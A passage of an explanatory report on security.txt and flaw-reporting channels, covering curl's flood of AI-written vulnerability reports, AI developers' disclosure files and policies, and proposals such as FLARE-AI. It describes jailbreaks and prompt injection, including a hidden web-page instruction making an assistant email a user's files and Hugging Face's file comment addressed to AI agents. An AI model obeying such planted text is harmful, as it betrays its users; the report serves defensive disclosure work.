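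Half of the sites would get their warning through what may be the worse address, which is an ethical problem. The researchers could limit the harm by choosing a minor flaw and sending the report to the other address if the flaw was still there after 30 days. Even a week's delay would be hard to justify for an exposed banking key. Results from a minor flaw would apply most directly to other minor flaws, since teams may treat urgent ones differently.

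Some of the security@ messages would end up in the listed contact's mailbox, because many companies forward one address to the other. The researchers should keep these sites in the trial, because finders want to know how much the choice of address matters in practice, and at these sites it makes no difference.

The trial would show which address finders should use, but not whether publishing a file improves delivery at an organisation that doesn't have one. To test that, researchers would have to try to persuade a random half of such organisations to publish a file, then later report a flaw to all of them. The email campaign at German universities persuaded only 6.5% of recipients. At that rate, if publishing a file raised the repair rate by ten percentage points at the sites that adopted one, the rate across all the sites asked would rise by less than one point. Detecting that difference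 would take more than 150,000 sites with the same flaw.

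## Handling the reports that arrive

Foudil and Shafranovich warn that security.txt makes it easier to flood an organisation with spam, and that more people will send unchecked scanner output. Attackers can also list a stranger's address in a file on their own site, so that the stranger receives the site's reports. A report may itself be malicious, so the team should open attachments and run a finder's code on an isolated machine. Foudil and Shafranovich leave each organisation to weigh this extra work against the benefits.

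The file may also encourage people to look for flaws, although it doesn't give them permission to test the site. A missing file doesn't prohibit testing, but Foudil and Shafranovich warn that some owners might treat it as a ban and respond with hostility to someone who reports a flaw. It is unknown whether publishing a file leads to more testing.

### Unwanted mail before the AI reports

Poteat and Li suggest that spam or poor reports may be why 5.2% of the sites in their survey, about 390 domains, removed the file, but they didn't ask the owners. A single hosting company could have caused all of these removals by changing its shared template. Poteat and Li also take the disguised email addresses in some files as a hint that publishers fear spam, which is plausible but doesn't show that those publishers received any.

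Mertens (2022) saw no large rise in spam after publishing security.txt files, and one finder used the file to report a critical flaw in a honeypot. *Who's Looking at Your security.txt File?*, a diary entry for the security training company SANS, reports about 12,650 requests for the file on several websites since March 2019, or roughly ten a day. The most common client was a software library, and Mertens suspected that most of the clients that looked like browsers were also programs. Some requests came from Nuclei, a vulnerability scanner. A few visitors followed links from bounty directories, one of which listed a Mertens domain that had never offered a bounty.

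Security teams use the term "beg bounties" for unsolicited reports, often of something trivial, that come with a request for payment. *State of the Security.txt* describes how a script can collect sites that have a security.txt file, scan each one and send the result with a PayPal address. Its author confirms that people do this but gives no numbers, and there appears to be no published count of such requests.

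At Asana, where the author worked, less than 7.5% of reports reached the security team in 2022. Customer support staff read the security@ mail first and sent most finders to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, whose staff tried to reproduce each flaw. Support staff passed especially sensitive cases directly to the security team. The rest of the reports could include duplicates and reports from finders who gave up when support staff sent them elsewhere, so they were not necessarily junk. Asana also paid well for valid reports, which probably attracted more reports, both valid and invalid.

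Germany's DAX companies gave a more favourable account of the reports they receive in the 2023 questionnaire. According to *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, three companies estimated that 80–100% of their reports were valid, one estimated 60–80% and one 20–40%. Two had received between 11 and 100 reports in the past year, and the highest answer was up to 1,000. So few companies replied that those with a well-run process may be over-represented. The answers also cover all reports to the companies' disclosure programmes, not just those that came through security.txt.

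### How AI changed the reports to curl

The curl project has the best public record of what happened next. Its software runs in perhaps thirty billion installations, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), but only a handful of people handle its vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project and writes that blog, has documented each change to its reporting process:

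| Period | Reward | Where to report |
|---|---|---|
| Until late January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne, although security.txt listed email first |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub's private reporting form, with email still first in security.txt |
| March to June 2026 | No | HackerOne |
| July 2026 | No | Nowhere, except for customers with a paid support contract |
| From 3 August 2026 | No | HackerOne |
| From 26 October 2026 | No | HackerOne for serious flaws, public GitHub issues for the rest |

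The first row's contact order comes from the copy of the file on FireBounty's *curl.se* (2023), a page in a bounty directory.

In 2025, the trouble was "AI slop", reports in which a chatbot described flaws that did not exist. According to a July message on curl's mailing list, the team considered ending the bounty to remove the incentive but decided to wait. By August, Stenberg was seeing a "rather intense flood of rubbish" and planning to leave HackerOne (curl list archive, 2025). The team ended the bounty in January 2026. The announcement on daniel.haxx.se cited AI slop, worse reports from humans and a growing wish to find fault instead of helping.

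Solar Designer (2026) copied the team's new security.txt to a mailing list on 25 January, in *Vulnerability management and Open Source*. In a comment above the contacts, the team was equally blunt, offering gratitude but no money and threatening to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for worthless reports. Only people who open the file will see that warning, because programs skip comments.

Reports fell sharply in February. Stenberg couldn't tell whether the cause was the missing reward or the move to GitHub, since both had happened at once. GitHub proved unsuitable because it emailed the full text of each report, and the team could neither publish invalid reports nor hold a discussion that the finder couldn't see.

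daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes about twice as many reports after the return to HackerOne in March as in 2025. Almost all were written with AI, but the slop had gone. The team confirmed 15% or 16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. The project still paid no reward, so money can't explain the rise. Better AI models are the most likely cause. By early June the project was receiving more than one report a day and had thirteen vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, more than ever before, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*.

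The better reports increased the workload, because a team can quickly reject an invented flaw once it recognises the type, but has to investigate, fix and announce a real one.

In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and Django, reported the same trend. In a comment reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, a Linux kernel maintainer describes a rise from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day within about two years. Most of the recent reports were correct, and the kernel team had to recruit more maintainers. NLnet Labs, which makes the DNS software Unbound, wrote that handling reports had become a full-time job for the entire Unbound team and was delaying new features.

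The surge in reports may be partly due to a backlog of old bugs that AI has made easy to find. In *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) finds this plausible but adds that projects must check new code just as closely before accepting it. In the autumn, Stenberg still didn't expect the surge to ease for several months.

### A month without reports

The curl team stopped accepting reports for all of July 2026. *curl summer of bliss* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) announced the dates two weeks in advance, and the team delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. curl issues its own CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, and must therefore respond to some critical reports within 72 hours. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted the risk of breaking that rule during the pause.

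Nothing went visibly wrong. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) mentions no emergency and one report sent to Stenberg's private address, which he ignored. The maintainers felt relieved and returned to work they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to keep access to the team. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried, but they may not have read the announcement.

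One quiet month is weak evidence that a pause is safe. The team wasn't looking at reports, so it couldn't know what it had missed. Stenberg conceded that it was too early to tell whether attackers had benefited.

### Moving minor flaws into the open

The pause gave the team a rest but didn't reduce the number of reports. Since 26 October, finders have had to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so this moves most reports out of the private channel. daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that the maintainers label each report for assessment and that anyone may comment on it or help with the fix. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. The team accepts that risk only for flaws that it thinks would do limited harm.

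A batch of AI findings soon tested the new process. curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source code, and on 5 November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
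| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a suggested patch that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a real problem. Either figure could be described as the share of "valid" reports, so estimates such as those from the DAX companies are hard to compare unless each company says what it counted. The curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure.

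### Why curl refuses email

Stenberg gives three reasons for refusing reports by email. The team loses track of which cases are open when it handles several at once. It also wants to publish every report after dealing with it, including the invalid ones, which is difficult when the email thread is scattered. Finally, the team can block a sender in a mailbox but can't take account of how that person has behaved towards other projects.

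In February, the curl team still accepted emailed reports from people who couldn't submit them any other way. Under its current policy, the team asks finders not to report vulnerabilities by email at all, and reserves the security@ address for other messages.

The change shows that a contact can go out of date before the file expires. The January security.txt listed the email address first and had an expiry date of 25 October. Anyone using a saved copy in July would have seen that it had not expired and written to a mailbox whose owners had said they would ignore reports.

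Most organisations have less reason to refuse email. A web shop that receives five reports a year can keep track of them in a shared mailbox, and probably doesn't plan to publish the invalid ones.

### Whether outside reports are still special

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks maintainers should reconsider how much they owe to finders. He starts from the traditional arrangement, in which maintainers may ignore an ordinary bug report but owe a prompt answer and public credit to a finder who reports a vulnerability privately, because that finder tells them about the flaw and gives them time to fix it before attackers learn of it.

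Valsorda argues that AI has removed the value of both the knowledge in a vulnerability report and keeping the report private. Maintainers can run a model on their own code and get much the same findings, so the knowledge is no longer scarce. Attackers can run one too, so keeping the report private protects users less. The scarce resource is now the time needed to work out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. A security@ mailbox has about the same proportion of useful findings as a model's raw output. Valsorda makes an exception for finders the maintainers already trust. Days before writing this, Valsorda had thought curl's pause went too far, but could no longer find a good argument against it.

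Keeping a flaw secret does little good once several people have reported it. A contributor to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list archive, points out that such a flaw is probably easy to find and already close to public.

But maintainers may miss a flaw they could have found, and until they find it, their users depend on someone else reporting it. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the report within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It considered a successful attack very unlikely, but called the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Tong had used OSS Scanner, which curl did not join until late October. If the team had ignored outside reports in September, the flaw would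 have remained until somebody else found it.

Valsorda's point about attackers is also a reason not to ignore reports. If attackers can easily find the same flaw, leaving it unfixed is more dangerous than it used to be. Stenberg gives a similar reply to people who urge the project to ignore anything made with AI, saying that the flaws are real however people find them.

The September case doesn't entirely refute Valsorda. An AI model presumably found the flaw, as Valsorda would expect, and a well-known company might qualify for the exception for trusted finders. A project that already scans its own code could reasonably put outside reports in the same queue as its own findings and rank them all by likely harm, but it would still have to read them.

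The argument is even weaker for the ordinary websites that publish most security.txt files. Valsorda writes about open-source code, which anyone can examine. A website's code is usually private, and the flaw may be in a server setting or an exposed spreadsheet that scanning the code would not reveal. The person who finds it may be a customer who has just seen a stranger's order. An owner could also use AI to test the live site, but many small organisations won't.

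### Choosing how to receive reports

Every way of reducing bad reports also loses some good ones:

| Choice | What it filters out | Good reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Open mailbox | Little except ordinary spam | Those caught by the spam filter or forgotten in a long thread |
| Structured form | Bulk email and reports without basic details | Automated warnings, and flaws that don't fit the questions |
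| Bounty platform | Banned users and, if platform staff check reports, flaws they can't reproduce | Those from people who won't open an account or want to stay anonymous |
| Required proof | Guesses and unchecked scanner output | Flaws that somebody noticed but can't safely demonstrate |
| Automatic acknowledgement | Nothing | Those whose finder mistakes the reply for action and stops following up |

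curl's account requirement has already put some people off. One reader of daniel.haxx.se commented that they would never report a vulnerability under that rule, and another noted that finders at legal risk may need anonymity. Two comments can't show how many reports a platform loses, but they are a reason to list a mailbox as well, if the team is willing to read it.

Requiring proof used to be a good test of a reporter's effort. According to a guide on daniel.haxx.se, reports should include a reproducer (a script or program that triggers the flaw) and preferably a patch. AI now makes reproducers easy to write. The 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, but 40 weren't vulnerabilities. A reproducer helps to show that a fault exists, but the team still has to judge whether the fault is a vulnerability.

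Asking for proof can also do harm on a live website. A finder who has seen another customer's order might open fifty more to make the report convincing. The policy should state that one example is enough and that finders should use their own test accounts where possible. Someone who noticed the flaw by accident should be able to report it without testing anything.

A more useful requirement is a short summary in the finder's own words. Stenberg's guide asks for a few sentences on what the problem is and what harm it could do, because a person who can't write them probably doesn't understand the flaw. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* argues for stating such expectations in the policy, since a very long report, right or wrong, takes longer to judge. Finders who don't write the team's language well should be free to use a translation tool.

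AI can also help the people who receive reports. A finder quoted in Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) calls AI filtering of reports easy and extremely effective, but gives no figures. A sender could write a report to mislead the filter, so it is safer to let the software sort the queue and suggest duplicates than to let it delete reports that nobody has read.

An automatic acknowledgement is useful because silence has become harder for reporters to interpret. A contributor to Openwall warns that many projects now discard AI-made reports without replying. The acknowledgement should state when a person will read the report, whether the organisation pays rewards and how to send missing details. It should not imply that somebody has already read the report. curl's policy promises a reply from a member of the security team to confirm that.

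For most small organisations, a shared mailbox with an automatic acknowledgement and a one-page policy is enough. A form is worth adding when staff keep asking reporters for the same details, and a platform is worth adding when several people are handling many cases at once. Rewards should come last because they bring more reports of every kind.

### When not to publish

A small organisation needn't avoid security.txt for fear of spam. *State of the Security.txt* expects small security programmes to receive little spam, which fits Mertens's experience, although both accounts date from 2022. Having nobody to act on genuine reports is a better reason to hold back. One DAX company warned that a bounty programme can't be run "on the side", and even a plain mailbox needs some regular attention.

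Before publishing, the organisation should be able to name a person who will check the contact at least once a week, a deputy for holidays and somebody who can fix the site. The person who fixes the site can be an outside supplier. The organisation doesn't need to finish setting up a disclosure programme first.

If nobody at the organisation can read the reports, it can ask its web or hosting company to be the contact. If that company declines, publishing no file is better than listing a contact that nobody answers. The organisation should still keep an ordinary contact on its website that staff answer.

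A team that only needs a break can point its Contact line to a web page that gives the date it will start accepting reports again and an emergency contact for flaws that can't wait. The team should restore and test the original line on the day it reopens.

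## How AI developers publish channels for reports of flaws

The main AI developers use security.txt much as other software companies do, to collect reports of flaws in their websites, apps and servers. Reports about a model's behaviour must often be sent elsewhere, and some developers exclude them from their security programmes altogether. An AI flaw report is an outsider's report of unsafe or unintended behaviour in an AI model or system, whether or not the behaviour is a security vulnerability. For example, someone might report that a chatbot can be made to give dangerous instructions, or that a recruitment tool marks down older applicants. A security team may not consider itself responsible for the recruitment flaw because it involves no attacker.

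### The developers' files

The table describes copies of the files from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The details for Microsoft come from a bounty directory's page, *Microsoft (bounty programs)*, which shows the file's fields but not its original text. Any of these companies may have changed its file since the date shown.

| Developer | Date of copy | Meets RFC 9116? | Expires | First contact |
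|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 June 2026 | Yes, but Canonical names a different host | 31 December 2026 | HackerOne form |
| Google (google.es) | 24 June 2026 | Yes | 1 April 2030 | Web form |
| Hugging Face | 10 September 2026 | No, the email address lacks mailto: | 1 July 2030 | Email |
| Meta | 17 November 2025 | No, the date is in the old email style | 6 November 2024 | Web form |
| Microsoft | 20 September 2026 | Has both required fields | 23 September 2026 | Web form |
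| OpenAI | 14 November 2025 | No, there is no Expires line | None | Bugcrowd page |
| xAI | 12 February 2026 | No, free text sits among the fields | 7 June 2026 | Email |

Excluding Microsoft, four of the six files break the rules, each in a different way. A free validator would catch all four faults, so probably nobody had run one. A person could still find a contact in any of the files within seconds. Google's files broke the rules in 2022 and had a misspelled Acknowledgments field in 2024, but the 2026 copy is valid.

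The expiry dates are less reassuring. Meta's file had expired more than a year before the copy was made, and Microsoft's had three days left. Google and Hugging Face set their expiry dates almost four years ahead.

OpenAI's older security.txt file, on cdn.openai.com, has a signature from January 2023 and an expiry date almost exactly a year later, but it was still online in February 2026. The newer file, on openai.com, which the company signed in March 2025, has no expiry date. Both list disclosure@openai.com, an address OpenAI was still publishing in late 2025, almost two years after the older file expired.

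xAI put most of a disclosure policy into its file, including payouts from $250 to $20,000 and a clause that limits its liability to $200. It is also the only one of the seven to give an address for model behaviour there. xAI wants safety@x.ai to receive reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It wants the same for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. But the address appears in free text and not in a Contact line, so a program would find only vulnerabilities@x.ai and send the report to the wrong team. xAI also warns that writing directly to security@x.ai may cause delays, which makes the usual guess a poor one.

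A search found no security.txt file for DeepSeek or Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, though both accept reports of flaws. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a button on DeepSeek's website leads to security@deepseek.com, but DeepSeek publishes no policy on how it handles reports. Its terms of use also forbid testing for vulnerabilities without permission, so someone who reports a flaw may be admitting to breaking them. Alibaba runs a bug bounty on HackerOne that covers only listed targets, and it takes reports about some of its other systems on its own platform.

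### Checking Hugging Face's file by hand

Hugging Face's file is short enough to check line by line:

1. The Contact line gives security@huggingface.co without the mailto: prefix. This makes the file invalid, and seven characters would fix it.
2. The Expires line has the right format but a date in July 2030, far beyond the recommended year.
3. The language and hiring lines are fine.
4. There is no Policy line. Hugging Face did have a disclosure policy in 2025, and it welcomed reports of new kinds of AI flaw, but a finder who relies on the file won't learn that it exists.

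The rest of the file is a comment addressed to AI agents. In it, Hugging Face suggests that agents told to find vulnerabilities try CyberGym, a public benchmark, because there is "no need to hack us". The company does not say in the file why it added the comment.

An ordinary parser skips comments, but an AI agent that reads the file as text will probably read them too. It is unknown whether any agent has acted differently because of them. An attacker who hijacks a file could rewrite its comments to send a finder's agent to a false address. Anyone who uses an agent to look up contacts should have it treat comments as information about the site and never as instructions.

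### Which reports the policies accept

A contact is of limited use if the team behind it rejects the kind of flaw the finder has. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in a policy. Among the policies that named specific flaws, acceptance varied widely:

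| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of a private model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because companies readily accept reports of AI flaws that threaten something they already protect, such as customer data or trade secrets. In its rules for AI reports, Google (2023) accepted attacks that extract the exact weights of a confidential model (the numbers it learned in training) but excluded those that recover them only approximately. This gives a triage team a clear test, which is seldom available for harmful output. The most common reasons for exclusion in Piao and colleagues' sample were that the finding had no demonstrable security impact, that the model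 was behaving as expected, and that nobody could reproduce the result reliably.

Policies that don't mention AI are harder to interpret. Piao and colleagues put 115 companies (44%) in this group, and some of them do accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy didn't mention AI. Another 49 companies in the group use a bounty platform whose form lets finders select an AI category.

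For the main developers, more detail comes from the survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, from Meta's bounty page and from Microsoft's severity guidelines for AI flaws. Together with Piao and colleagues' findings and xAI's file, they give this picture for 2025 and 2026:

| Developer | Treatment of reports about model behaviour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepts: invites reports on model safety, though its model safety bounty was by invitation only |
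| Google | Splits: takes three of four kinds of prompt attack, and sends harmful content to separate channels |
| Hugging Face | Accepts: names AI flaws and leaves the list open |
| Meta | Accepts security bugs in Meta AI, but excludes results that nobody can reproduce consistently |
| Microsoft | Splits: rates manipulation of a model by its security impact, and assesses harmful content separately |
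| OpenAI | Excludes from its security bounty, but has a separate form for content |
| xAI | Redirects to its safety address |

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on all seven companies' products would therefore need to read seven sets of rules that treat it differently.

The policies also often exclude the kinds of failure that reach the public. Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, and misinformation another 15%, but few security programmes accept reports of these problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, where scandals are more likely to appear than quietly fixed security bugs, so the true mismatch between policies and failures is probably smaller.

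### Where a model differs from a website

security.txt works because a website has an owner and a fixed address. The finder asks the host that has the flaw, and whoever controls the host can usually repair it. This holds for much of what an AI developer runs, including its chat website, its apps and the servers behind them. It also holds for software the developer sells. In March 2026, Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, published *Mistral AI Studio API files input filtering and access restriction*, an advisory on a flaw that let a malicious user reach files they shouldn't see. The advisory gives a severity score of 7.0 out of 10, a range of affected versions and a version that fixes the problem. A customer can compare version numbers and know whether to update.

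AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists a flaw in Mistral's model Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501. Testers examined the model as run by Together AI, a company that serves other developers' models to its own customers. They used Garak, a program that sends a model known attacks. AVID (2026) reports that the model passed 184 of 256 prompt injection attempts, or 71.9%.

It isn't obvious who should receive this result. A finder who follows RFC 9116 starts with the host, api.together.ai. Together AI's file points to HackerOne, but its Policy line links to a privacy page, so the finder can't learn from the file whether the company wants reports about models it didn't make. Together AI could filter out some attacks before they reach the model, and Mistral could train a better version, but neither company can repair the copies that other people have downloaded. Some of those people will have fine-tuned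 their copies (trained them further for their own purposes), which may have reduced or worsened the flaw.

No standard sets the pass rate at which a model counts as safe from prompt injection, so 71.9% has no agreed meaning. Even if a fix raised the rate to 90%, one attempt in ten would still succeed. If the 256 attempts were independent, the figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, and a second test of the same size would have to differ by about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. One screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving can't show whether the failure happens every time or once in a thousand attempts. A developer may also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so the finder needs to record the date as well as the model's name.

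The same flaw can affect many developers. In March 2025, CERT/CC notified DeepSeek about a jailbreak that it was also raising with other AI companies. Cullen's note for CERT/CC lists DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected". For ordinary software, this normally means the product doesn't contain the faulty code. DeepSeek acknowledged that the technique bypassed restrictions, but called it a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. A reader who saw only the status would conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted the attack.

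### Proposals for a shared reporting system

Researchers have proposed replacing the separate inboxes with a common system. One influential proposal is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. *FLARE-AI* adopts that paper's broad definition of a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets somebody violate a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one. According to Piao and colleagues, the wider campaign seeks standard reports, legal protection for testers, and relays that pass a report along the supply chain.

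*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how the relays might work. A coordination centre would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. A company that serves Llama to its own customers could presumably subscribe to the same tag as Meta, which would solve part of the Together AI problem. But the finder has to know which model to tag, and a shop's customer service chatbot may not reveal whose model it uses.

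Longpre and colleagues came closest to building such a system. The existing forms they surveyed asked for between 7 and 53 items of information. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Most forms asked for a model's name but not for details that developers said they needed, such as the version and whether the finder had used the website, the API or another company's product. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

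Their own system, FLARE-AI, is a web form that begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

FLARE-AI provides a form for reporting AI flaws and produces a machine-readable report. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so a person reporting an accident doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. When the finder names an affected model, FLARE-AI suggests organisations that should be told. The finder can choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, or download the report without sending it to anyone.

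The third question stops the normal process. Even possessing such material can be a crime, so a finder who attaches it as evidence may break the law, and so may the person who opens it. FLARE-AI explains where to report it instead. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave comparable guidance.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several recipients have committed to accepting the reports. The researchers have not yet measured whether more flaws get reported or fixed. A trial should also check whether the form leads to more worthless reports. Sending one form to a dozen companies saves a careful finder a day's work, but it also lets a careless finder send them all the same worthless report, which AI has made easy to write. Sharing a serious flaw widely before anyone has a fix also gives more people the chance to leak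 it. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by storing no reports centrally and letting the finder choose the recipients.

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, already accepts reports of flaws in models from many companies. Its rules vary by model. For example, it excludes jailbreaks about illicit substances for several of Anthropic's models, and reports of extracted system prompts for others. A shared programme can therefore spare finders from looking up each developer's address, but they still need to check what each team will accept.

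Law has done less to create a channel for outsiders. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an early reporting duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. It does not give the public an address for reporting flaws, and a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as an incident. FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators.

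### The case against a single inbox

A developer could avoid much of this confusion by sending every report to its security team, but few do, for good reasons.

Security teams handle flaws that someone can fix. OpenAI says it excludes model issues because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Fixing one may take months of research or a new round of training, and the report stays open until then. Google likewise told finders that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible. If thousands of people send variations of the same jailbreak, a report of a flaw that exposes customers' data may be delayed.

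Reports of security vulnerabilities and reports of model flaws also need different handling. A security engineer wants one reliable demonstration and a severity score, while someone assessing bias or dangerous advice needs many attempts and perhaps a doctor or lawyer to judge the answers. Secrecy matters for an unfixed hole in a server, but other developers may benefit from hearing early about a widespread model failure. Bounties are also harder to design for model flaws, because paying for each harmful answer would reward people for rewording the same prompt.

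When a developer has separate inboxes for safety and security reports, the person who finds a flaw has to choose between them, and the categories overlap. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an AI assistant email a user's files to a stranger, the incident is both a prompt injection and an ordinary data breach. xAI asks people to report prompt injections to its safety address, but of the 14 policies in Piao and colleagues' study that mention prompt injections, ten treat them as security flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses and that even experienced AI researchers struggle to choose the right one. The separate channel can also be worse for the finder. Piao and colleagues found that none of the eight companies that sent AI issues to an alternative contact offered a reward there.

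The objections concern who assesses a report, not where it arrives. A developer can keep two teams and two queues and still accept any report at either address, as long as staff forward misdirected ones the same day. A few questions at the start of a web form, like those in FLARE-AI, could sort most reports. Small developers gain little from having two mailboxes because the same few people would read both.

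### A sample file for an AI developer

A developer with separate teams can already publish both contacts using only registered fields:

```
# Security flaws in our websites, apps, API and software
Contact: https://example.com/report-security
Contact: mailto:security@example.com

# Unsafe or unintended model behaviour, including jailbreaks
# Not sure which to use? Either team will forward your report.
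Contact: mailto:model-reports@example.com

Policy: https://example.com/security-policy
Policy: https://example.com/model-report-policy
Bug-Bounty: True
Preferred-Languages: en
Expires: 2027-10-31T12:00:00Z
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://www.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://api.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
```

The security contacts come first so that automated notifications about a server flaw go first to the right team. Including the model address stretches the meaning of Contact a little, since Foudil and Shafranovich define the field as a way to report security vulnerabilities. A developer who considers that too loose can put the address only in the model policy, but finders will then have to open another page.

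The three Canonical lines prevent the mismatch found in Anthropic's and Together AI's files, but the developer still has to serve the file from all three hosts. The policies should explain which reports can earn a bounty.

The model policy has to do more work than an ordinary disclosure policy. It should cover:

- which models and versions the team deals with, and whether it wants reports about fine-tuned copies or about its models on other companies' services
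- what to record: the model, version, date, settings and route of access, along with the number of attempts and how many failed
- what testing the company permits, in terms that agree with its general terms of use
- what finders must never attach, above all child sexual abuse material, and where to report it instead
- whether the company may pass the report to other developers, and whether the finder can object

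A policy for reports of model flaws should also promise finders something the developer can deliver. OpenAI's policy for vulnerabilities in its software offers finders credit in the published advisory if they ask for it. A model flaw may never have an advisory, so a developer could instead tell the finder whether it reproduced the behaviour, how often the behaviour occurred and whether the next version does better.

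### Two fields that might help

Programs can't tell from the sample which address is for model behaviour. A new field could solve this, and a second could help with models that one company makes and another serves. Neither of these exists today:

```
AI-Flaw-Contact: mailto:model-reports@example.com
AI-Models: https://example.com/models.json
```

AI-Flaw-Contact would work like Contact, but for reports about model behaviour. A service such as FLARE-AI could read it instead of maintaining its own list of addresses, and people who report ordinary server flaws in bulk would know not to use that address. AI-Models would link to a list of every model the company makes or serves, with each model's developer and a contact. If api.together.ai had such a list, someone who found a flaw in the model from the AVID test could see that Mistral had trained it and write to both Mistral and Together AI.

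A developer could add these fields now, but other people would have little reason to support them before IANA registered them. The experts who review registration requests might object that model behaviour lies outside vulnerability disclosure. The contact field is more likely to be registered, since some of the flaws it would cover, such as prompt injection, are clearly vulnerabilities. The list of models would first need an agreed format and companies willing to reveal whose models they use, which many may regard as a trade secret.

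Neither field would settle what counts as a flaw. DeepSeek received the jailbreak report through CERT/CC without trouble and still answered that it was not affected. The fields also wouldn't set a pass mark for test results, and a finder or coordinator would still have to send the report to each developer whose model shares the weakness.

They would also not help with a model running on somebody's own computer, where there is no website to check. The developer of such a model can put the contact address in the documentation or in a SECURITY.md file next to the weights, so that people who copy the whole folder get the address too. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version can delete that address or, more helpfully, add their own.
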